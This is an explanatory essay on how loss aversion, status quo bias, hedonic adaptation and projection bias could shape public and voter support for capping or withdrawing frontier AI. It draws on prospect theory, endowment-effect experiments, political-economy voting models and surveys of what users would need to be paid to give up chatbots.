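# Loss aversion and hedonic adaptation as obstacles to slowing frontier AI

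## Loss aversion, status quo bias and hedonic adaptation

In polls, majorities say they want the development of artificial intelligence (AI) to slow down. People usually answer these polls before any restriction has taken anything away from them, so the results don't show whether their support would last once one did. Psychologists and economists have studied three tendencies that could affect whether it lasts. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain (loss aversion), stay with the arrangement already in place (status quo bias), and get used to good and bad changes alike (hedonic adaptation). Each tendency can make a restriction harder or easier to accept, depending on what it takes away.

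Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A slowdown is any measure that delays the development or release of more capable models. For example, a government could require months of safety testing before each release, or limit the computing power that a company may use to train a model. A cap is a stricter slowdown that bars models more capable than today's but leaves existing ones in use, so someone who drafts letters with a chatbot can keep doing so. A withdrawal takes away a product or model that people already use, so the letter-writer has to find another way to work.

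### Reference points and the value function

A reference point is the state against which a person judges an outcome to be a gain or a loss. An employee who counted on a bonus of $1,000 and receives $600 may feel $400 poorer, although her bank balance has gone up. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, losing a $20 bill upsets a person more than finding one pleases them. A forgone gain is a benefit that a person never receives, such as a pay rise that an employer considered but rejected. People generally resent missing out on a rise less than they resent a pay cut of the same amount.

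Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built these ideas into prospect theory, a description of how people choose under risk. In its usual form, the value v of an outcome x, measured from the reference point, is:

v(x) = u(x) if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ · u(−x) if x < 0

Here u is a function that rises with the size of the gain or loss and equals zero at zero. λ (lambda) is the loss-aversion coefficient, the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. A λ of 1 means no loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and set u(x) = x^0.88. With those numbers, a gain of 10 has a value of about 7.6, and a loss of 10 has a value of about −17.1. Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit counts for a little less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers in *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory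 Parameters* and found that the average results fit this pattern.

### Mugs, wine and default options

Prospect theory began with gambles, but the same asymmetry seems to show up when people trade ordinary goods. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe a wine-loving economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and saw the price rise to $200. He occasionally drinks a bottle, but he would neither sell one at $200 nor buy another at that price. This is the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more to give something up than one would pay to get it. Economists measure it by comparing willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take to give something up, with willingness to pay (WTP), the most they would pay to get it.

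In the standard demonstration, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs that sold for $6 to every other student in a Cornell University class, then let the students trade. Because the mugs were handed out at random, about half of the 22 should have changed hands as students who cared little for them sold to students who liked them. Instead, the students made four, one, two and two trades over four rounds. The median owner would not sell below $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. Confusion about the rules cannot explain this gap, because the same students had just traded tokens with a fixed cash value as theory predicts. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, the paper reporting the experiment, found that the gap persists in markets where people have a chance to learn.

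A second version of the experiment better matches the difference between a cap and a withdrawal. Researchers at Simon Fraser University divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a mug and named their selling price. Buyers named the price they would pay for one. Choosers received no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Sellers and Choosers faced the same choice, since both would go home with either a mug or cash. Yet the median Seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median Chooser at $3.12, close to the Buyers' $2.87. Most of the gap between Sellers and Buyers therefore came from reluctance to give up a mug they already had. A withdrawal puts people in the Seller's position, while a cap leaves them nearer to the Chooser's because they have never had the more capable model.

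Surveys about fairness show the same pattern. Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a car dealer who takes advantage of a shortage. When the dealer added $200 to the list price, 71 percent called it unfair, compared with 42 percent when the dealer stopped offering a $200 discount. The customer pays $200 more in both cases, but losing the discount looks like a forgone gain.

Status quo bias means preferring the present arrangement because it is the present one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, describe a colleague who ate the same ham and cheese sandwich every working day for 26 years. In experiments, they also asked 486 students questions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read that they had inherited cash and could choose among four investments. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that switching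 would cost almost nothing. Students were more likely to choose an investment when the money was already in it. From the overall results, the researchers calculated that if two options were equally popular in a neutral setting, 59 percent of people would choose whichever one was made the status quo. With four equally popular options, 38.5 percent would choose the status quo instead of 25 percent. The bias was weaker where people already had strong preferences.

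Defaults can have the same effect outside the laboratory. Around 1990, New Jersey's default car insurance policy was cheaper but limited drivers' right to sue, and 83 percent of drivers kept it. Pennsylvania's default was the more expensive policy, with the full right to sue. When researchers presented the two schemes to separate groups of people, 23 percent chose to buy the full right to sue under New Jersey's rules, while 53 percent chose to keep it under Pennsylvania's.

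Status quo bias could work for or against a cap on AI. A cap preserves the tools people have now, which should make it more acceptable than a withdrawal. But someone who has grown used to a better model every few months may see regular releases as the status quo and a cap as a departure from it. People's reference points depend partly on what they expect and feel entitled to, as well as on what they already have, so an engineer or investor who has counted on the next model can experience a cap as a loss.

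The asymmetry can also favour restriction. In a 1980 study, Thaler asked people how much they would pay for a vaccine against a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and how much they would demand to accept the same risk in a medical experiment. Most demanded more than ten times what they would pay. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that ordinary loss aversion can explain so large a gap, and suggest that people feel more responsible for a risk they take on than for one they fail to remove. Whatever the cause, people who take today's world as the reference point and see more capable AI as a new danger have reason to demand very large benefits before accepting it.

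### How strong is loss aversion?

For decades, researchers used Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 as the typical value of λ. The number came from 25 graduate students choosing among lotteries with no money at stake. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, estimated λ at only 1.31.

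Most of the difference seems to come from which estimates each team included and how those estimates were calculated. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments with lotteries in which people could either win or lose, and only those whose raw data they could get. This left 19 estimates from 17 articles, all refitted to the same version of prospect theory. Brown and colleagues used estimates as originally reported, from laboratory experiments, surveys, stock prices and television game shows, so their data mixed many methods and versions of the theory. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the working paper behind the later article, reports lopsided estimates, with a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69 before any adjustment. Selective publication may have raised the average somewhat. Unpublished papers gave estimates about 0.27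 lower, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Some critics think the problem lies in how loss aversion is measured, not only in which studies are chosen. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, object to a common way of measuring λ, in which people accept or reject a list of coin-toss bets. In one such list, the possible win is always $100 and the possible loss is $10, $25, $50 or $100. Because no loss is larger than the win, someone who answers at random gets an average λ of about 3.5, which looks like extreme loss aversion but is only noise. Zeif and Yechiam included losses both smaller and larger than the win and shuffled the order. About half of the participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, and the average λ was 0.92. Across five studies with 2,001 people, loss aversion was absent for small sums,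 barely visible for losses averaging $40 (λ of 1.16), and clear only for larger amounts such as $100 (λ of 1.54).

Loss aversion depends on context as well as the size of the stakes. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) cites well-known demonstrations in which a small change of wording removes the effect. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) reviews the critics' arguments and concludes that loss aversion is real but occurs only under some conditions, and that inertia could account for much of the evidence from mug experiments and studies of defaults. For example, a student who keeps a mug may not care enough to trade it.

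A λ between 1.3 and 2 is a reasonable working range when the stakes are substantial, but a λ from coin tosses is at best a rough guide to how people would react to losing a piece of software. More than four-fifths of the studies that Brown and colleagues collected used money as the reward, and the team deliberately excluded research that compares WTA with WTP for goods. Zeif and Yechiam found only a weak correlation between a person's λ in gambles and the size of their endowment effect. If the critics are right about stakes, casual users of a chatbot would show little loss aversion, and people who rely on one for much of their work would show more.

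### Hedonic adaptation as a moving reference point

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the pleasure or pain of a change as people get used to it. O'Brien (2026), in *Bored?*, gives the example of a new phone, which is thrilling to unbox and soon feels like an outdated brick. One way to describe this is to let the reference point move towards whatever a person currently has. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, use a simple rule of this kind:

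s(t) = (1 − γ) · s(t−1) + γ · c(t−1)

Here c is what the person consumes in a period, and s, the reference point, is the level they are used to. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they adjust. What they feel depends on the difference between c and s.

Suppose a new AI service is worth 10 a month to a user who has never had anything like it, and the gap between the user's reference point and that value halves each month (γ = 0.5). The reference point climbs from 0 to 5, then to 7.5, then to 8.75 after three months. Suppose the provider then removes the service. The last column below applies Brown and colleagues' λ of 1.955 to the losses and treats u as a straight line to keep the arithmetic simple.

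| Month | Service received | Reference point | Gain or loss | Weighted by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 (service removed) | 0 | 8.75 | −8.75 | −17.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.38 | −4.38 | −8.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.19 | −2.19 | −4.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.09 | −1.09 | −2.1 |

By the third month the user hardly notices the service, but losing it hurts more than getting it pleased them. A person who never had the service feels neither the gain nor the loss. This difference is the main reason to expect more resistance to a withdrawal than to a cap, and to expect that resistance to grow during the first months of use.

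The same rule also brings the reference point back down. Three months after the removal, the monthly loss is an eighth of its initial size. Opposition to a withdrawal may therefore be strongest in the first weeks, if people do adapt. Loewenstein and colleagues note that adaptation is hindered by uncertainty about whether a situation is permanent and by repeated reminders of how things used to be. A temporary ban with no clear end date, in a country whose neighbours still use the product, would create plenty of both.

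### Adaptation is often incomplete

People do not always adapt as fully as the user in the example does. In the classical view, which Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) review in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, happiness always returns to a baseline, as if people were on a "hedonic treadmill". Later evidence has weakened the case for the strong version of this view. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) proposed five revisions to it, including that people differ in their baselines and that the baseline is not neutral. The economics site Econlib quotes the article's passage on a study that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their satisfaction with life fell by a moderate to large amount, and they showed very little sign of adapting.

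How far people adapt to AI is a newer question. In *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025) argue that users' satisfaction rises logarithmically as the technology improves, so each further improvement adds less. In their account, users start out excited, lose interest and settle down, though a new capability occasionally revives their interest. The argument is conceptual, and the paper includes no measurements of satisfaction.

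Some measurements exist for companion-like chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They rated warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month. The sadness they reported when conversations ended rose, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

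This partly fits the idea that people's reference point moves, since participants came to enjoy the chatbot less but became upset at the prospect of losing access. It also suggests a limit to that idea, because people may tire of a chatbot's company and still find it just as useful, in which case they would still be worse off without it after the initial shock had passed. The participants were volunteers in a month-long trial, and the experiment ended before anyone could see how long their regret lasted.

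### Projection bias

People are also poor at predicting their own adaptation. Projection bias means underestimating how much one's tastes will change after getting used to something new. A familiar relative of the same mistake is shopping for food while hungry and coming home with too much. Loewenstein and colleagues express it as a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

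Here u(c, s) is what the person will feel about consuming c in the future state s, and u(c, s′) is what they would feel about it in their present state s′. The number α (alpha) measures the bias. When α is 0, the person predicts correctly, and when it is 1, they assume their tastes will never change.

In the earlier AI service example, with α at 0.5 and λ ignored, a person who has not yet tried the service has a reference point of 0, so being without it does not feel like a loss. They predict that losing it after three months of use would feel like a loss of about 4.4, half the true 8.75. Once they are used to the service, they overestimate how much they would still miss it three months after its removal, predicting a monthly loss of about 4.9 when the true figure is 1.09. So people may take up a tool without realising how hard it will be to give up, and later fight its removal because they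 do not realise how well they would cope.

In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, owners of a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while buyers offered $1.85. Researchers then paid each side for guessing the other's price accurately. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both sides got the direction of the difference right but underestimated its size. People make a similar mistake about far more serious changes. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

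Projection bias affects judgements about a cap too, because people have to imagine models that they have never used. In *Why a technologically enhanced future will not be as good as we think*, the philosopher Nick Agar (2015) argues that people overrate how much happier new technology will make future generations. They imagine their own delight at living in a world of starships, forgetting that people who grow up there will find starships ordinary. He calls this process "hedonic normalization". Because people overlook it, he argues, they accept reckless risks in pursuit of progress. If Agar is right, people would forgo a smaller gain under a cap than they expect.

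When a reader asked why anyone would improve conditions they had got used to, Agar replied that technological progress does make things better, but by less than people imagine. The size of that gap surely depends on the technology. A faster chatbot may soon feel ordinary. But if a cap delayed a treatment for a disabling disease, the evidence on disability suggests that many of the patients waiting for it would not simply get used to their disability.

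## A voting model of resistance to change

Loss aversion describes how one person reacts to a change, but whether a country restricts AI depends on the combined reactions of millions of people. *Loss Aversion in Politics* (Alesina and Passarelli, 2019) models how loss-averse people vote. In the model, a majority can vote to keep a policy that it would never have chosen if the policy were not already in place.

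### How the model works

In the model, voters choose the level of a single policy, such as a tax rate or the number of months an AI company must spend on safety testing before it releases a system. A higher level brings more benefits and more drawbacks. Each extra month of testing adds a little less safety than the month before, while its drawbacks stay the same or grow. Voters weigh the two differently. One may worry a great deal about dangerous AI, while another mostly wants better tools soon.

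Without loss aversion, the policy already in place makes no difference. Each voter wants to raise the policy level until another unit would bring no net benefit. Two candidates who care only about winning will both propose the level the median voter wants, since half the electorate would like more and half would like less.

Alesina and Passarelli then make the status quo the reference point. If a voter considers raising the policy, the extra costs are losses and get extra weight. If the voter considers lowering it, the benefits that would disappear get the extra weight. Let B′ be the benefit to a voter of one more unit of the policy, starting from the status quo, and let C′ be its cost. The voter wants more only if B′ is greater than λC′, and wants less only if C′ is greater than λB′. In between, the voter wants no change in either direction:

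1/λ ≤ B′/C′ ≤ λ

When λ is 1, this range shrinks to the single point where benefit equals cost. When λ is 1.955, the average that Brown and colleagues found, it covers everyone for whom the benefit of one more unit is between about half and twice its cost. The status quo survives if the median voter is in this range.

Alesina and Passarelli write these conditions differently, because their λ is only the extra weight on a loss. The full weight in their formulas is 1 + λ, so a full weight of 1.955 means λ = 0.955. A footnote in their article gives λ as about 2.25, which makes sense only as the full weight. Putting 2.25 into their formulas would give each loss a weight of 3.25.

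### What a restriction has to be worth

Suppose a rule would take away AI services worth $10 a month to a voter who values the added safety at $15. The rule would leave her $5 better off, but if losses count 1.955 times as much as gains, losing the services counts as $19.55, so she votes against it. Once the rule is in force and she has got used to it, repeal would mean losing the safety. She would then vote for repeal only if she valued the safety at less than about $5.12, which is $10 divided by 1.955. Voters who value the safety at between $5.12 and $19.55 will therefore oppose the rule before it passes and defend it once they are used to it.

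A cap is different because the voter never had the $10 of services. She counts them as a forgone gain worth $10, so she accepts the cap. Her support is stronger if she expects AI to become more dangerous without a cap and sees that danger as a loss. But if she was already counting on the next model, the cap feels like a withdrawal of services she already had.

| Restriction | Services count as | Safety counts as | Her vote | Support requires safety worth more than |
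|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, with safety seen as a gain | $19.55 | $15 | No | $19.55 |
| Withdrawal, with growing danger seen as a loss | $19.55 | $29.33 | Yes | $10 |
| Cap, with safety seen as a gain | $10 | $15 | Yes | $10 |
| Cap, with growing danger seen as a loss | $10 | $29.33 | Yes | $5.12 |
| Cap on a model she was counting on, with safety seen as a gain | $19.55 | $15 | No | $19.55 |

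Both sides of a debate about AI therefore have reason to compete over the reference point. Alesina and Passarelli use current policy as the reference point throughout their model, but they note that aspirations or politicians' promises could replace it. They suggest that a political leader may be someone who can change what voters compare a policy with, with Margaret Thatcher and John F. Kennedy as possible examples. An AI company that announces a model a year early might have a similar effect on its customers.

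The results also depend on voters weighing benefits and costs separately. A voter who first subtracted $10 from $15 would see a gain of $5 and accept any of these restrictions. Weighing them separately seems plausible when a rule removes a familiar app today and lowers the chance of a disaster that may never happen, since the two are hard to compare. It is less plausible when people experience the benefit and the cost together.

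### Entrenchment and moderation

The starting point still matters when voters change a policy. Suppose that p months of required testing bring a voter a benefit of t · ln(p) at a cost of p, where t differs from voter to voter. Without loss aversion, she wants t months. With loss aversion, she wants to raise a requirement below t/λ only to t/λ, lower one above λt only to λt, and keep any requirement in between.

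A median voter with a t of 10 raises the requirement to 5.1 months if the law currently requires one month, and cuts it to 19.6 months if the law requires 24. She keeps any requirement between 5.1 and 19.6 months. Alesina and Passarelli call this entrenchment, meaning that a society with a history of strict regulation tends to stay fairly strict even when it loosens its rules, and likewise for a permissive society that tightens them. Loss aversion differs here from a simple dislike of change, because a voter who faced only a fixed amount of trouble in changing the law would go all the way to 10 months if she changed it at all.

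Loss aversion also moderates opinion. Suppose the law requires 10 months. A voter who would want 2 months without loss aversion asks for 3.9 with it, and one who would want 30 asks for 15.3. Everyone whose ideal lies between 5.1 and 19.6 months is content with the law, so small shifts in opinion have no effect. An AI accident that raised the median voter's ideal from 10 months to 15 would leave the law unchanged, while one that raised it to 30 would increase the requirement to 15.3 months.

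Alesina and Passarelli (2015), in the working paper version of *Loss Aversion in Politics*, show that when the future suddenly becomes risky, fewer voters want to keep current policy, because it no longer guarantees the benefits they are used to. Those who want change are split between wanting more of the policy and wanting less. A frightening surprise from AI could therefore increase demands for both stricter and looser rules. Once voters come to expect the risk, their attachment to the status quo grows again.

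A new policy should become harder to repeal over time. In the testing example, a bare majority raises the requirement from 1 month to 5.1. After people get used to it, everyone with an ideal between 2.6 and 10 months wants to keep it, so more than half the electorate would oppose going back. Alesina and Passarelli call this the political endowment effect. Their main illustration is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. More Americans opposed than supported it when it passed, but in January 2017, with Donald Trump promising to repeal it, a majority favoured it for the first time. The timing fits loss aversion, since a majority came to support the law just as people faced losing it. But Americans had also lived with the law for almost seven years, so they may have learned from experience that it helped them.

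The published article extends the argument to parties that want to win only to enact their preferred policies. When one party wins and its policy becomes the new status quo, the other party has to move towards it to stay competitive. Alesina and Passarelli suggest that this may partly explain Bill Clinton's pro-market policies after Ronald Reagan's presidency. In *Negative voters?* (2020), Lockwood and Rockey found some support in US House elections for a related prediction, that loss-averse voters lead incumbents to adjust their positions less than challengers do when opinion shifts.

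### Young and old voters

People feel the loss from a change mainly at the start, but they can enjoy its benefits for as long as they live. Alesina and Passarelli divide time into periods, each long enough for people to get used to a new policy. For a voter with n periods left to live, the weight on a loss falls from λ to:

1 + (λ − 1)/n

Suppose the withdrawal in the earlier example takes away $10 of services and adds $15 of safety in every period. A voter with one period left compares $15 with $19.55 and rejects it. A voter with two periods left compares $30 of safety with $20 of lost services plus a one-time extra $9.55, and narrowly accepts.

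The model therefore predicts that older societies change their policies less often and in smaller steps. Older voters can also have more influence than their numbers suggest. In one example in the working paper, the government provides too much of a public good. 53 percent of young voters want to cut it, and 77 percent of old voters do not. The old need to be only one-ninth of the electorate to block the cut, because they are much more united.

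As evidence, Alesina and Passarelli point out that older people favour redistribution less than younger people with the same income do. This is weak support, because older people may simply dislike redistribution. Under the model, they would also resist cuts to existing redistribution.

The length of a period also matters a great deal. If people get used to losing a chatbot within a few months, even most elderly voters have dozens of periods left, and loss aversion should hardly affect anyone who plans that far ahead. So the model predicts strong resistance to a withdrawal only if people adapt slowly or vote with the near future in mind. Alesina and Passarelli acknowledge that researchers know little about how long people take to get used to a new policy.

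### Why reforms might start small

Shortsightedness can take the form of projection bias, which Alesina and Passarelli include in the working paper but not in the published article. Their voters adapt to a new policy in one period but expect to need two. This raises the weight on a loss to:

1 + (λ − 1)(1 + α)/n

Here α is again the strength of projection bias. At its maximum of 1, a voter expects to feel the full loss again in the second period. Suppose the median voter would ideally like 10 months of testing, the law requires one month, and she has four periods left. She would raise the requirement to 8.1 months without projection bias, but only to 6.8 months with an α of 1.

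Alesina and Passarelli argue that voters then discover that adapting was easier than they had feared, and vote to go further. They offer this as a reason why reforms are often modest at first and more radical later. The modest start follows from the formula, but the further step requires another assumption, that experience corrects the voter's bias. By the second vote, she has only three periods left in which to enjoy any further change. If her bias is as strong as before, the weight on a loss rises from 1.48 to 1.64, and she leaves the requirement at 6.8 months. If experience has completely corrected her bias, the weight falls to 1.32 and she raises the requirement to 7.6 months. A modest first restriction on AI would therefore lead to stricter ones only if people learned from living with it, and even then the second step might be small.

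### Resistance without loss aversion

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that voters without any psychological bias can also reject a beneficial reform, simply because they don't know whether they will be among the winners.

In a hypothetical vote on a trade reform, 40 of the 100 voters work in an industry that the reform will help and 60 in an industry that it will hurt. Twenty of the 60 will manage to move to the growing industry. This means 60 people will gain 0.2 each and 40 will lose 0.2 each, so the reform benefits a majority and raises total income. If all the voters knew whether they would gain or lose, it would pass 60 to 40. But the workers in the shrinking industry don't know which 20 of them will succeed in moving. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.067, so all 60 vote no and the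 reform fails.

Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. Suppose 10 people know they will gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes yes. Afterwards, the 70 losers know who they are and can repeal the reform. Voters who reject a good reform never learn who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this asymmetry favours the status quo. It would also explain why business groups in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms that authoritarian governments imposed, and then became their strongest defenders.

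The same logic could apply to slowing AI. Most workers might benefit from more time to adjust, yet vote against a slowdown because they can't tell whether they would be among those it helped. But once a cap was in place, nobody would find out who would have gained from the models it prevented, which could make the cap hard to lift.

In *Resistance to Reform*, a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's article, Ciccone (2004) uses their model to show that uncertainty does not always work against reform. Some workers pay to prepare for a new industry before they learn the full cost of moving. Once they have spent that money, moving may be worthwhile even if they would have opposed the reform had they known the total cost at the start. They then vote to keep the reform. A required safety test for AI could gain support in a similar way as companies hired testers and built their schedules around it.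 Growing support for a rule after it takes effect therefore does not prove loss aversion.

### Telling the two explanations apart

One way to separate loss aversion from uncertainty as causes of resistance is to tell people exactly how a reform will affect them. This should remove resistance that comes from uncertainty but not resistance that comes from loss aversion. Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014), in *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, ran an experiment of this kind with 320 people, most of them economics students, at the University of Bremen. They voted in groups of five, and everyone started with 240 points. In one version, two members knew that a reform would give them 126 points each. Of the other three, one would also gain 126 and two would lose 69, but none of the three knew which of them would gain.

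These three faced an average loss of 4 points, so Fernandez and Rodrik's theory predicts that they would block the reform. But 10 of the 16 groups passed it in the first vote, compared with 12 of 16 when everyone knew their own outcome, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Loss aversion doesn't explain the result either, since with a λ of 1.955 the gamble would have felt like a loss of about 48 points to each of the three. Many participants apparently supported the reform, even at their own expense, because it raised the group's total by a fifth. The sacrifice was also small, since 69 points were worth less than €3, and people show little or no loss aversion over such sums. Paetzel and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Cason and Mui in which uncertainty did make reform less likely.

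Letting people try a policy is another possible test. The economist Lynne Kiesling argues in *Status Quo Bias, Policy Change, And Experiment* that if uncertainty is the main obstacle, trials that reveal the likely results should weaken resistance. In a laboratory experiment by Janusch, Kroll and colleagues (2020), *Learning to accept welfare-enhancing policies*, people chose between two congested routes and voted on a toll before, during and after trying it. Some initially voted against their own financial interest, but the majority voted in line with it after experiencing the toll, which looks like learning. But *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* reports that support for the city's road charge rose considerably while people's beliefs about its effects hardly changed, which is difficult to explain by learning alone.

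A survey about AI could avoid some of these difficulties by giving people precise information and varying only the starting point. Researchers could tell half the respondents that a rule would remove a model they already use, and the other half that it would bar an equally useful model they have never had. Both groups would read the same description of the AI they would end up with, how useful it would be to them and how much safer they would be. The two groups should give similar answers if uncertainty about winners and losers is the only source of resistance, but the people who would lose a model should be more opposed if loss aversion matters.

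## What people must be paid to give up chatbots and social media

Economists have measured how much people value a tool they use by asking how much money they would want to give it up. Half of American chatbot users would go without chatbots for a month for about $11, while roughly one in eight would refuse $500. Experiments in which people gave up a service suggest that they often miss it less than their asking price implies.

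### The price of a month without AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in return for money. Each person saw a single offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Someone who accepts $50 has a willingness to accept (WTA) of $50 or less, and someone who refuses it has a WTA above $50. The researchers could estimate the whole range of valuations by comparing answers across offers, without asking anyone to name a figure.

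The team surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, and kept 1,908 of the second group after quality checks. It recruited them all through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The team used quotas to match the samples to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but excluded anyone who had never used generative AI. The results therefore describe only users of generative AI, who made up about 56 percent of American adults in late 2025.

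The researchers then fitted a logit curve, which gives the probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars:

Pr(accept p) = Λ(α + β · ln p)

Here Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the answers, and this α has nothing to do with projection bias. Because the curve uses the logarithm of the offer, doubling it from $10 to $20 counts for as much as doubling it from $100 to $200. The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. Λ equals one half when its argument is zero, so:

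median WTA = e^(−α/β)

The mean WTA is the area under the curve of refusals:

mean WTA = ∫ [1 − Pr(accept p)] dp, from p = 0 to p = 500

A user who would accept no less than $30 refuses every offer below that and adds 30 to the area. The calculation stops at the highest offer, $500, so a user who would accept no less than $5,000 adds only 500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
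| Median WTA for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value to users per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The last row multiplies the mean by the number of users and by 12. Elsewhere the paper rounds the 2026 median to $11.40, and it twice gives the 2025 median as $2.27 without explaining why this differs from the table. With either 2025 figure, the median more than tripled in eight months. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median was $0.52.

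Individual valuations have since stopped rising, at least for now. *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the same project's results, puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. That is 6 percent more than in March, but the average user's valuation fell slightly over those months, so all the growth came from new users.

### Most users would quit cheaply

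In March 2026, the mean payment respondents required to give up chatbots was almost eleven times the median, because a minority of users value chatbots very highly. Twelve percent of respondents turned down $500. If each of them is counted at $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50 mean, or nearly half.

The published means and medians are enough to reconstruct both curves, with a β of about 0.36 for 2025 and 0.41 for 2026. They imply the following shares of users who would refuse each offer:

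| Offer for a month without AI | Would refuse, July 2025 | Would refuse, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 61% | 73% |
| $10 | 40% | 51% |
| $50 | 27% | 35% |
| $100 | 23% | 29% |
| $500 | 14% | 18% |

On the 2026 curve, 18 percent of people refuse $500, but only 12 percent actually refused it. The curve may therefore overstate the number of holdouts and the mean. The median is less sensitive to this problem.

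In an election, a person who would quit for $5 has as much say as one who would refuse $500, so the median matters more than the mean. A majority of users would accept even a complete withdrawal if they valued the added safety at more than about $11.50 a month. This figure does not need to be multiplied by λ, because a selling price already includes any loss aversion the seller feels. Adults who don't use AI would lose nothing directly. Only about one adult in six both uses AI and would refuse $100 to go without it for a month.

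How strongly people feel matters more outside elections. People who would refuse $500 have good reason to write to their representatives, join a lawsuit or look for a way around a ban, while those who would have taken $5 have little reason to campaign for a ban. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation. With other characteristics held constant, the median valuation was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users. It was $9.10 higher for people who used AI for work, about half of the respondents, than for those who didn't. A college degree made no clear difference. Resistance to a withdrawal would therefore probably come mainly from people who have built AI into their daily routine.

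These figures are for losing every AI tool at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools did not place a higher value on them than people who used only one placed on theirs. This suggests that a typical user could switch easily if a single product disappeared. Some users do become attached to a particular model, as OpenAI discovered when it withdrew GPT-4o.

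### Hypothetical offers

Nobody in these surveys received money or lost a chatbot, and people may answer differently when an offer is real. Some evidence suggests the method works anyway. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) compared hypothetical choices with experiments in which people had to give up Facebook to collect their payment, and found consistent results. But Facebook was more familiar in 2018 than chatbots are now, and its users had had longer to learn what it was worth to them.

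The one-month horizon is another limit. Someone can put off a difficult spreadsheet for a month but not for a year, so the researchers suggest that people might require more than twelve times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month. Hedonic adaptation should have the opposite effect, since the second month without a tool should hurt less than the first. The monthly cost of a permanent ban could be above or below the survey's figure, depending on which effect is stronger.

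The surveys also measured only WTA, not willingness to pay (WTP). Other researchers have asked people to bid for chatbots. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI models, participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models. Participants whose bids at least matched the cost of providing the service could receive access at that cost, so they gained nothing by bidding too low. But such bids come from different people than the survey answers and concern different products, so they cannot show how far the same user's WTA and WTP differ.

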